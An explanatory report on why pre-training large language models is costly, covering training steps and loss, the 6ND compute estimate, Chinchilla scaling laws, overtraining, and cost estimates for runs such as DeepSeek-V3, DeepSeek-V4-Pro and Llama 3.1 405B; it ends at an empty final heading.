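# Why pre-training large language models is so costly, and how the cost limits the number of full training runs

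## What is pre-training, and what counts as a full run?

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage in making a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In this stage, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of web pages, scientific papers, computer code and other writing. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the other techniques of modern AI as mostly ways to make use of what pre-training produces. A run at the largest scale uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a developer makes few of them and has to decide most of the model's design before each one starts.

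DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one example of the scale of pre-training. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026).

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Before training starts, the developer fixes a vocabulary of tokens (DeepSeek-V4's has about 128,000), and a program called a tokenizer splits all the text into these tokens. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Active parameters are the ones used to process a given token. In a conventional "dense" model, nearly all parameters are active. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, so about 3% of its parameters are active for any one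 token.

### One training step

Training begins with random parameters, so the first predictions are worthless. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the cycle that the training program then repeats. The program takes a batch of text from the corpus. For every position in the batch, the network assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary, using only the earlier tokens in the same text. The program then converts the probability of the actual next token into a penalty that shrinks as the probability rises. The loss is the average of these penalties.

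Backpropagation then uses calculus to compute, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Finally, an update rule called the optimizer shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch. The right answers come from the text itself, so the method can use trillions of tokens that nobody has labelled.

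*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and the network gives the right continuations the following probabilities, which are invented for the example. The penalty for each continuation is the negative natural logarithm of its probability.

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Penalty |
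|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The loss is the average of the last column, about 2.07. If the adjustment of the weights then raises the probability of "chocolate" to 0.20, the penalty for that token drops to 1.61 and the loss to 1.84. In general, for a text with T predictions,

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

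where p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) is the probability of the token at position t given everything before it. Another name for the loss is log-perplexity, because perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the loss. In the first version of the example the perplexity is about 8: the predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Greene uses logarithms to base 2 instead, which gives the same quantity in bits (2.99 here) and an interpretation to go with it. It is the smallest average number of bits per token in which anyone holding the model could store the text without losing anything.

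In real training, the loss starts much higher and ends at about the same value. A network that spread its guesses evenly over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.8. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) describes a model with two billion parameters that Argonne National Laboratory trained on 7.77 trillion tokens. The model's final loss was 2.03, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 13% for the right token.

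Losses from different projects are hard to compare. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes how the company built its small open model SmolLM3, notes that training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages because the next token in Wikipedia is easier to predict. The lower loss does not necessarily mean the model is more capable. Losses are also not directly comparable between models with different tokenizers, which split the same text into different units.

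The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters. The model learns slowly if the rate is too low, but if it is too high the updates overshoot, the loss shoots up, and the calculation can break down. Foreman recommends trying a range of rates for a few hundred steps each and choosing one just below the rate at which training collapses. This takes little compute compared with a failed run on thousands of machines. Developers also change the rate during training. DeepSeek raised it steadily over the first 2,000 steps, held it constant for most of the run, and cut it to a tenth of its peak near the end.

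DeepSeek-V4-Pro's batches grew during training to a maximum of 94.4 million tokens. Dividing the 33 trillion training tokens by that maximum gives about 350,000 steps, and the true number must be somewhat higher because the early batches were smaller. The steps have to happen in order, since each starts from the parameters that the previous one produced.

### Measuring and saving a run

One unit for measuring the work of training is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, on numbers with a fractional part. A run's total grows with the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, and it is so large that people state it in powers of ten. The news site PPC Land reports that the European Union's AI Act applies additional rules for systemic risk to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

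A GPU-hour is one accelerator chip in use for one hour. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common chips for this work. Training SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, took 384 chips 30 days, or 276,480 GPU-hours (384 × 30 × 24). The two units do not convert at a fixed rate, because chips differ in speed and spend part of each hour waiting for data or for one another.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training, from which training can resume. Besides the parameters, resuming requires the optimizer's running records (which take about twice as much space as the model), the position in the learning-rate schedule, the step number, the state of the random-number generator and the place reached in the data, according to Foreman. For a model with 20 billion parameters, one checkpoint took up 232 gigabytes.

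### What comes after pre-training

Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore put it through post-training, which usually starts with fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Raschka says that pre-training gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

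DeepSeek first made separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on each. It then trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' behaviour. Neither stage required training on the 33 trillion tokens again.

Post-training can take very little computing compared with pre-training. Hugging Face's first fine-tuning experiments on SmolLM3 took between 30 and 90 minutes on eight chips. Those were simple baselines, and at the leading companies post-training has become a large undertaking with a large effect. In November 2026 OpenAI published the base-model losses of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure,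 though they were released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. This is plausible, but the test set is small, and a change of tokenizer after GPT-4 may have distorted the comparison. Since early 2026, however, the loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

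The line between pre-training and post-training is blurry. SmolLM3's pre-training used a general mixture of text for 8 trillion tokens, then better-filtered code and mathematics for 2 trillion, then a final 1.1 trillion that included worked reasoning and instructions, which developers would once have saved for post-training. Many developers call these late phases mid-training. The phases continue training the same parameters to produce the same base model, so it makes sense to count them as part of one pre-training run.

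Inference is the use of a trained model to produce output. The network makes predictions as it does in training, but without computing a loss or updating its parameters. A developer pays for pre-training once per base model and for inference every time somebody uses the resulting model.

### Which runs to count

A full run is a complete pre-training run at the size and token count that the developer intends for a main model. DeepSeek-V4 had one product announcement but took two full runs by this definition. The company pre-trained V4-Pro, and it separately pre-trained V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, on 32 trillion tokens.

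The opposite error, counting every release as a full run, is probably more common, because a developer can release several models from one base. In April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as a new base and a new "pre-train", according to the web page *GPT 6*. He would not have needed to say so if every release number came with its own pre-training run. OpenAI's list of 13 models therefore does not show that the company did 13 full runs.

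Proxy runs are much smaller training runs that a developer uses to predict how a full run would turn out. Hugging Face describes two ways to make a run smaller. One is to train the full-size model on less text. For SmolLM3, the team trained the whole three-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the eventual 11 trillion. The other is to train a smaller model. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, but the company ran some of its tests on a model with three billion parameters, half a billion of them active. Most proxy runs are ablations, which change one feature and hold everything else constant. Hugging Face's standard ablation trained a one-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens. It took eight chips about a day and a half, or some 290 GPU-hours, a thousandth of the main run's total. The team ran more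 than a hundred ablations of various sizes. A laboratory that says it has done "hundreds of training runs" is almost certainly counting proxy runs.

A "restart" usually means resuming a run from its latest checkpoint after a machine fails, which loses only the work done since that checkpoint. DeepSeek also deliberately went back to earlier states when the training loss suddenly spiked. A run interrupted in these ways still counts as one run. Foreman, for example, calls Argonne's 7.77-trillion-token training "one continuous run" even though it depended on automatic restarts.

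A restart from scratch discards the trained parameters. SmolLM3 had trained on a trillion tokens when its test scores proved worse than those of an older, smaller model at the same point in training. The cause was a programming error in setting the random starting parameters, and the team began again. This counts as one full run and one abandoned attempt. The reset and the debugging around it used 46,080 GPU-hours, a sixth as much as the successful run.

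A simple count of runs can be misleading if it includes abandoned and unfinished attempts. By August 2026 Argonne had started at least six runs and finished two, both at the smallest size, two billion parameters. Its table of main runs listed those two, two attempts at 20 billion parameters that had covered 13% and 3% of their planned tokens, and one at 80 billion that had broken down after 14 steps. Foreman also charts a sixth run, of another two-billion-parameter model, which had reached 66% of its planned tokens.

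Continued training takes an existing base model and trains it on more text, perhaps to add a language or a specialist subject. The method is still next-token prediction, but training starts from the existing model's parameters instead of random ones. Hugging Face advises most people who want to develop a model to consider this first, since training an existing model on another trillion tokens costs much less than training a new one on ten trillion. Continued training can also serve as a proxy run. To choose the data for SmolLM3's later phases, the team took a checkpoint saved about 7 trillion tokens into the main run and trained copies of it on different mixtures for another 50 billion tokens.

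The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) take a model's lifecycle "to begin at the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted by PPC Land. Anything the same provider does to the model afterwards counts as part of the same model. Another company that modifies it becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to a law firm's comparison, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Counting models under these rules is therefore close to counting full runs, except that a large enough modification by another company also counts as a new model.

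Hugging Face argues that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. A team with 384 chips can keep up the quarterly pace if its models are the size of SmolLM3, which has three billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had about 16 times as many active parameters as SmolLM3 and was trained on three times as many tokens, so it took nearly 50 times the computation. At that size, a single run can take a large share of a developer's chips and money, so nobody trains several complete versions to keep the best one.

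## Why does a full run need so much computation?

The computation in a full run is about six times the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) derives this estimate from the structure of the transformer, the type of network used in nearly all large language models.

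### Where the six comes from

Most of a network's parameters are in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. When the network processes a token, the chip multiplies each number in a matrix by a value from the previous layer and adds the result to a running total. The forward pass, the stage in which the network makes a prediction, therefore takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one for the multiplication and one for the addition.

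Backpropagation then works through the layers in reverse, doing two calculations at each layer, each the same size as the forward one. The first finds how the loss would change with the layer's inputs, which the program needs before it can move on to the preceding layer. The second finds how the loss would change with each weight, which the optimizer needs. The backward pass therefore takes about 4 FLOP per parameter, which brings the total to 6. For example, a matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so each training token takes 2 million operations in the forward pass and 4 million in the backward pass. The optimizer's arithmetic adds very little, because it happens once per batch of millions of tokens.

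The table applies the formula to three models. The figures for DeepSeek-V3, the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4, come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024), and those for Llama 3.1 405B come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024).

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
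| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Meta gives the same total for Llama. At a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations per second, that run would take 1,200 years.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, more than Llama 3.1 405B, and the two models trained on nearly the same number of tokens. Llama still needed almost 12 times as much computation because it is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of its parameters for each one. Meta chose the dense design to make training more stable.

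### What the formula leaves out

The main omission is attention, the step in which the network compares each token with the earlier tokens in the same text. These comparisons use no parameters of their own, so N does not capture them, and their cost per token grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the extra forward-pass work per token as

2 × layers × context length × layer width

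where the context length is the number of tokens that the network handles as one text. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with a width of 16,384, and Meta did most of the pre-training with a context of 8,192 tokens. Attention then adds about 4% to the forward pass. With a context of 131,072 tokens, it would add about 67%. The proportions are the same for the backward pass.

This is a good reason to train on short texts first. Meta lengthened the context only in a later stage of training. DeepSeek started V4 at about 4,000 tokens and worked up to a million. By then the model was using a form of attention, described in *DeepSeek-V4*, that needs less computation because each token attends to only a selection of the earlier text. Even so, the work that 6ND omits could matter legally, because 6ND puts V4-Pro only 3% below the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU's additional rules apply.

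The formula also assumes that the chips do each calculation once. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and these can take up more memory than the chips have. A common remedy is to discard most of them and calculate them again when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the computation from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) report in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* that this added 30–40% to the running time of NVIDIA's training runs. They removed over 90% of that extra time by dividing the stored results among chips and recalculating only the ones that take a lot of memory but little arithmetic. Meta avoided recalculation when training on sequences of 8,192 tokens, and DeepSeek-V3's training repeated only a few operations that need little computation.

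6ND is accurate enough for models with short contexts. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a detailed count of operations for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The detailed count was between 1% lower and 10% higher than 6ND.

### Why parameters and tokens grow together

N and D are so large because the loss falls slowly as they increase. Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, measured how slowly by training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted this formula to the results:

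L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the final loss. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know exactly how a text will continue. The second term is the additional loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is that from training on a limited amount of text. Together they make up the reducible loss. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

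The formula suggested that the largest models of the time had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. DeepMind's own Gopher was one of them. To test this, the team trained a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Putting both models into the formula gives:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
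|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's smaller size hurts its performance a little, but the extra training text helps more. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, it scored 67.6%, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

The best split for any budget follows from a small trade. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and cuts the tokens by 1%, so that the compute stays the same. The size term shrinks by about α percent of its value and the data term grows by about β percent. If the gain is greater than the loss, the trade is worth making, and if it is smaller, the opposite trade is. At the best split the two are equal:

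α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

A larger budget therefore has to shrink both terms in the same proportion, which means raising both N and D. Combining this condition with C = 6ND gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Hoffmann and colleagues report these two exponents as 0.46 and 0.54. Two other methods they used, which did not depend on the formula, gave 0.50 and 0.50, and 0.49 and 0.51. So the best model size and the best number of tokens both grow roughly with the square root of compute, which means that compute grows roughly with the square of model size. The researchers estimate that a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained with 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and one with 10 billion parameters with 1.2 × 10²², about a hundred times as much.

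"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" led to a popular rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. For a model with N parameters, this makes the compute 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations. The best ratio varies with the data and the budget. Meta's small experiments before training Llama 3.1 405B pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. Meta also found that at large budgets, a moderate departure from the best ratio barely hurts performance.

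### Why Kaplan and colleagues got a different answer

Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models. They estimated that model size, N, should grow as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens, D, only as C^0.27. By that estimate, a model ten times larger would need about 23 times the compute, rather than 100 times. Models of the period fit this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

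Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues trained all their models with one schedule, which gradually lowered the learning rate over about 130 billion tokens. For smaller amounts of text, they used the loss from partway through these runs, when the learning rate was still high. That loss was higher than it would have been if the schedule had ended there, so training on less text looked worse than it was.

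The learning rate also rose over the first 1.6 billion tokens, which is very long for a small model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters needs only a billion tokens, so its run would end before the rate peaked. Small budgets therefore seemed to need more text than they did, and the amount needed seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased.

They also counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that handle the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model but a tiny share of a large one. When *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) copied their batch size and schedule and left the output layer out of the count, the result came close to the Kaplan law.

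Hoffmann and colleagues also tested the two recommendations directly by training two models with 10²¹ FLOP each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size the Kaplan law recommends, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to their own recommendation. The smaller model ended with the lower loss. This evidence favors the Hoffmann result, under which training a large model well takes much more computation than the Kaplan law implies.

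### Diminishing returns

By the same formula, halving the reducible loss takes about 91 times the compute. A developer must multiply N by 2^(1/α) to halve the size term and multiply D by 2^(1/β) to halve the data term. With the published exponents, these factors are 7.7 and 11.9. Compute is proportional to N × D, so it grows by a factor of 7.7 × 11.9.

This figure is probably too high. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 of the training runs from a chart in the DeepMind paper and fitted the formula again. The published version fitted the data badly, partly because the paper had rounded its values, especially β, from 0.2849 to 0.28. DeepMind's fitting program had also stopped before finding the best values, as the DeepMind team later confirmed. The published values imply about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind used 20 for Chinchilla,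 which is about what the refit implies.

| Version of the formula | α | β | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 91 times |
| The same fit before rounding | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 49 times |

The refit is more reliable, but the factor of 49 is approximate. Moving both exponents up or down by one standard error gives factors of roughly 40 and 60. The refit also has a higher E (1.82), so less of the loss counts as reducible.

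For Chinchilla, the refit gives a loss of 1.97, of which 0.16 is reducible. Halving the reducible loss would take about 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three-quarters of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. This would lower the total loss to 1.90 and raise the typical probability of the right token from 13.9% to 15.0%. Halving the reducible loss again would take about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 37 times Llama's compute. By the same formula, doubling the compute removes only about 12% of the reducible loss.

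Such small changes in loss can still matter a great deal. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, trained 47 models and found that at lower losses, a smaller further drop produces the same gain on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The evidence for diminishing returns is strong, but the exact rate is uncertain. When they fitted the formula to their own runs, some of which used far more tokens per parameter than DeepMind's, they got exponents of 0.18 and 0.24. With those exponents, halving the reducible loss would take more than 800 times the compute, though the fit was poor for their smallest model. *Skaling* (2026) uses a formula in which size and data interact. On one collection of runs, this cut the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two-thirds, but it hardly improved the longest extrapolations.

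### Why developers train past the optimum

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-token rule minimizes the loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the computation needed to use the model afterwards. A finished model uses about 2N FLOP for every token it processes or generates, so a smaller model takes less computation to run. Developers can make up for the smaller size by training on more text, which is called overtraining.

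Sardana and colleagues calculate the best model size and amount of training text by minimizing the total compute for training and inference at a given loss. In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model trained at the optimum for training compute alone, and expects the model to process 10 trillion tokens in use. The total is lowest for a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text. Training this model takes about 29% more compute, but the total for training and use is 28% lower.

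The refit formula gives a similar result. A model half the optimal size needs about 2.6 times as many tokens to reach the same loss, so training it takes 30% more compute, but each use takes half as much. The smaller model saves compute overall after it has processed 1.8 times as many tokens as the larger model would have needed for training, and a popular model can easily process more than that.

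Many developers train on far more tokens than the 20-token rule prescribes. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter. According to *UberWeb* (2026), the training took 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than half as much as DeepSeek-V3. The rule would have given a model of that size 160 billion tokens, so Alibaba used 225 times the prescribed compute. This ratio is a poor measure of waste, though, because a model trained on 160 billion tokens would have been much worse.

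How far a mixture-of-experts model is past the optimum is harder to determine, because the answer depends on whether we count active or total parameters. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter and V4-Pro on 673, but per total parameter they were trained on 22 and 21. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to dense models, so it doesn't show which count to use.

Reinforcement learning is another reason to keep models small, since the model has to generate a huge number of attempts during training. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts leading models at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, and attributes this to the inference compute that developers save in reinforcement learning and deployment. The paper does not show how it arrived at the number. If the number is right, the refit formula implies that a model at 100 times the ratio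 is about a quarter of the optimal size, is trained on 24 times the tokens, and uses about six times the pre-training compute to reach the same loss.

Users may also want a model to try a problem many times. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) considers how to train a model when the compute for answering is fixed. One attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as ten attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model. If the small model succeeds 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of the ten will be right 89% of the time. Across eight tasks, the best models were much smaller and trained for much longer than the Chinchilla law recommends, and the result held after fine-tuning. But all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. Extra attempts also help only if there is a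 way to identify the right answer.

Overtraining cannot lower the loss below E plus the size term, however much text a developer uses. Sardana and colleagues trained their smallest model on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and its loss was still falling, but they found that formulas fitted at ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimate the benefit of the extra text. The estimate of a sixfold increase in pre-training compute is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

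## What does a full run cost in money and energy?

The price of a run depends on its total computation, the speed of the chips, the share of that speed that the run manages to use, and the cost of an hour on one chip. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, combine them in one formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

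Peak FLOP per second is the fastest rate at which a chip can do arithmetic. Utilisation is the share of this rate that is used for the model's own calculations, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Everything before the last multiplication sign is the number of GPU-hours. Denain and Wu work at Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that has produced many of the public estimates of training costs.

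### A worked example

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 6ND is 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. NVIDIA's H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower memory and slower connections to other chips, has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 35% utilisation, it does about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. If DeepSeek trained the model on H800s at that rate, the run took 7.8 million GPU-hours, which cost about $16 million at $2 an hour.

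Denain and Wu estimate utilisation at 15–35% and prices at $1.50–3.00 an hour, treating the ends of each range as the 10th and 90th percentiles. V4-Pro would cost $12 million under the most favourable combination and $55 million under the least favourable, though both extremes are unlikely. If utilisation and price vary independently, the median cost is about $25 million, with an 80% chance that the cost is between $15 million and $44 million.

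Two other large runs suggest that good developers reach the top of the utilisation range. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours, according to its technical report, and Meta reports 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. Dividing each model's 6ND by its GPU-hours gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip for both, or 35% of the 16-bit peak. So $16 million is a reasonable estimate for V4-Pro if DeepSeek used similar chips about as efficiently.

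The peak and the utilisation have to refer to the same number format. DeepSeek-V3 did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster. Denain and Wu take the H800's 8-bit peak as 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which puts DeepSeek-V3's utilisation at 23%. Combining the 8-bit peak with a utilisation of 35% would underestimate the cost by about a third.

### Why estimates for the same model differ

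Published costs for OpenAI's GPT-4 range from $40 million to $800 million, mostly because sources define cost differently. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main definitions.

| Way of counting | What it includes | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | The value that the hardware lost during the final run, plus electricity | $40 million |
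| Cloud rental | The final run's chip-hours at public rental prices | $79 million |
| Whole development | Amortised hardware and energy for experiments and the final run, plus research staff | About $140–190 million |
| Buying the cluster | The full price of the chips, servers and network | $800 million |

The amortised cost rests on the idea that a cluster is still worth something when the run ends. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more computation per dollar. Cottier and colleagues assume that this makes a chip lose about 28% of its value in a year, and they charge the run for the part of the loss that falls within it:

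amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the continuous annual rate at which the hardware loses value. The value per chip includes a share of the server and the network. For example, a hypothetical chip worth $40,000, including that share, would lose about $1.47 an hour. At the same rate, a cluster loses 5% of its value in about two months, which is why GPT-4's amortised cost can be a twentieth of the price of its hardware.

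Rental prices also have to cover the building, the owner's financing and profit, and the hours when nobody rents the chips. Cottier and colleagues found that cost estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high on average as those from the amortised method. They expect the rental-based estimates to overstate what leading developers pay, since these companies usually own their chips or negotiate private rates.

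The assumed rental price of a GPU can affect a cost estimate more than any other input. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that Llama 3.1 405B cost about $170 million to train, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). That is about $5.50 for each of the 30.84 million GPU-hours Meta used. At $2 an hour, the same run would cost about $62 million.

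The two methods differ most for Google's Gemini Ultra, with an amortised cost of $30 million and an AI Index estimate of $192 million. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and does not sell them, so they have no market price. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a TPU v4 chip cost about $2,200 to manufacture and a comparable GPU would have sold for about $12,100. They used a value between the two, about $5,200. A company that makes its own chips avoids paying another company's profit margin, but the size of the saving is uncertain.

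To estimate the full cost of developing a model, Cottier and colleagues assumed that total computation, including experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning, was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. They estimated staff costs from the list of contributors in each model's paper, the share of working time each person probably gave to the project, and typical pay at AI companies. For most models, their median assumption was that each contributor spent a fifth of their working time on the project and received total compensation of $330,000 a year.

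They applied this method to GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29–49% of the total cost, computing hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%. GPT-4's hardware cost over its whole development was about $90 million, which implies the total of $140–190 million in the table. That total may be too low, because Denain and Wu have since found that final runs account for less than a quarter of R&D compute spending at the three companies they examined.

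The amortised cost best measures the resources that a run uses up, and Cottier and colleagues recommend it where the data allow. But the purchase price is a better guide to who can attempt a run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes leading systems with more than 100,000 chips and hardware costs of billions of dollars. To have exclusive use of such a system for three months, a company has to buy it or find an owner who will rent it out on those terms.

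### What the $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3 covers

The best-known figure for a single run is DeepSeek's $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the GPU-hours in the model's technical report by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context length | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
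| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek said in the report that the total excluded earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the hardware. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $82 million at a hypothetical price of $40,000 each.

The figure became famous in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. Many investors concluded that developers would need fewer chips than expected, and NVIDIA's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January. Demand for AI chips did not decline over the next eighteen months. The reinforcement learning for R1 cost about $294,000, according to a later paper cited by Taboga.

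Taboga notes that DeepSeek reported most of these costs itself and that later analyses questioned them. The GPU-hours are plausible, however, because they match the 6ND estimate of computation if the GPUs ran at a utilisation that Meta also achieved. Anyone can count the parameters in the published model, but outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek for the number of training tokens.

Comparing DeepSeek's $5.576 million with other published costs can be misleading. The AI Index's figure for Llama 3.1 405B, $170 million, is 30 times as much, but it implies a higher GPU rental price of about $5.50 an hour. At that price, the DeepSeek run would have cost about $15 million. Llama would then cost 11 times as much, which is close to the ratio of the two models' computation. DeepSeek therefore paid about as much per operation as Meta did and saved money by needing fewer operations.

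### How fast the cost has grown

Cottier and colleagues measured the trend up to the end of 2023. They started with a database of 796 notable models and kept the 276 released after September 2015 that had an estimate of training compute. From these they selected 41 that were among the ten most compute-intensive models when they appeared. They combined the models' chip-hours with 142 historical prices for 24 types of hardware.

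The amortised cost of hardware and energy grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs calculated from rental prices grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. Leaving out the models trained on TPUs, whose prices are the least certain, raised the amortised rate to about 3. The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the cost estimate for any individual model, because an error that affects all the models equally does not change the trend.

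On average, AI chips made up 44% of the amortised cost of a final run. The rest of the server made up 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. These shares leave out staff costs, so they differ from the shares for a model's whole development.

If costs kept rising by a factor of 2.4 a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion at the start of 2027. Some people in the industry expected this sooner. Cottier and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent less, about $500 million on all the final runs behind the models it released in that period.

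Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. According to the same page, training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives annual cost growth by a factor of about 3.4, close to the reported figure. Better chips have offset only part of the growth in computation, even though reaching any fixed level of performance has become cheaper.

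### The costliest known runs

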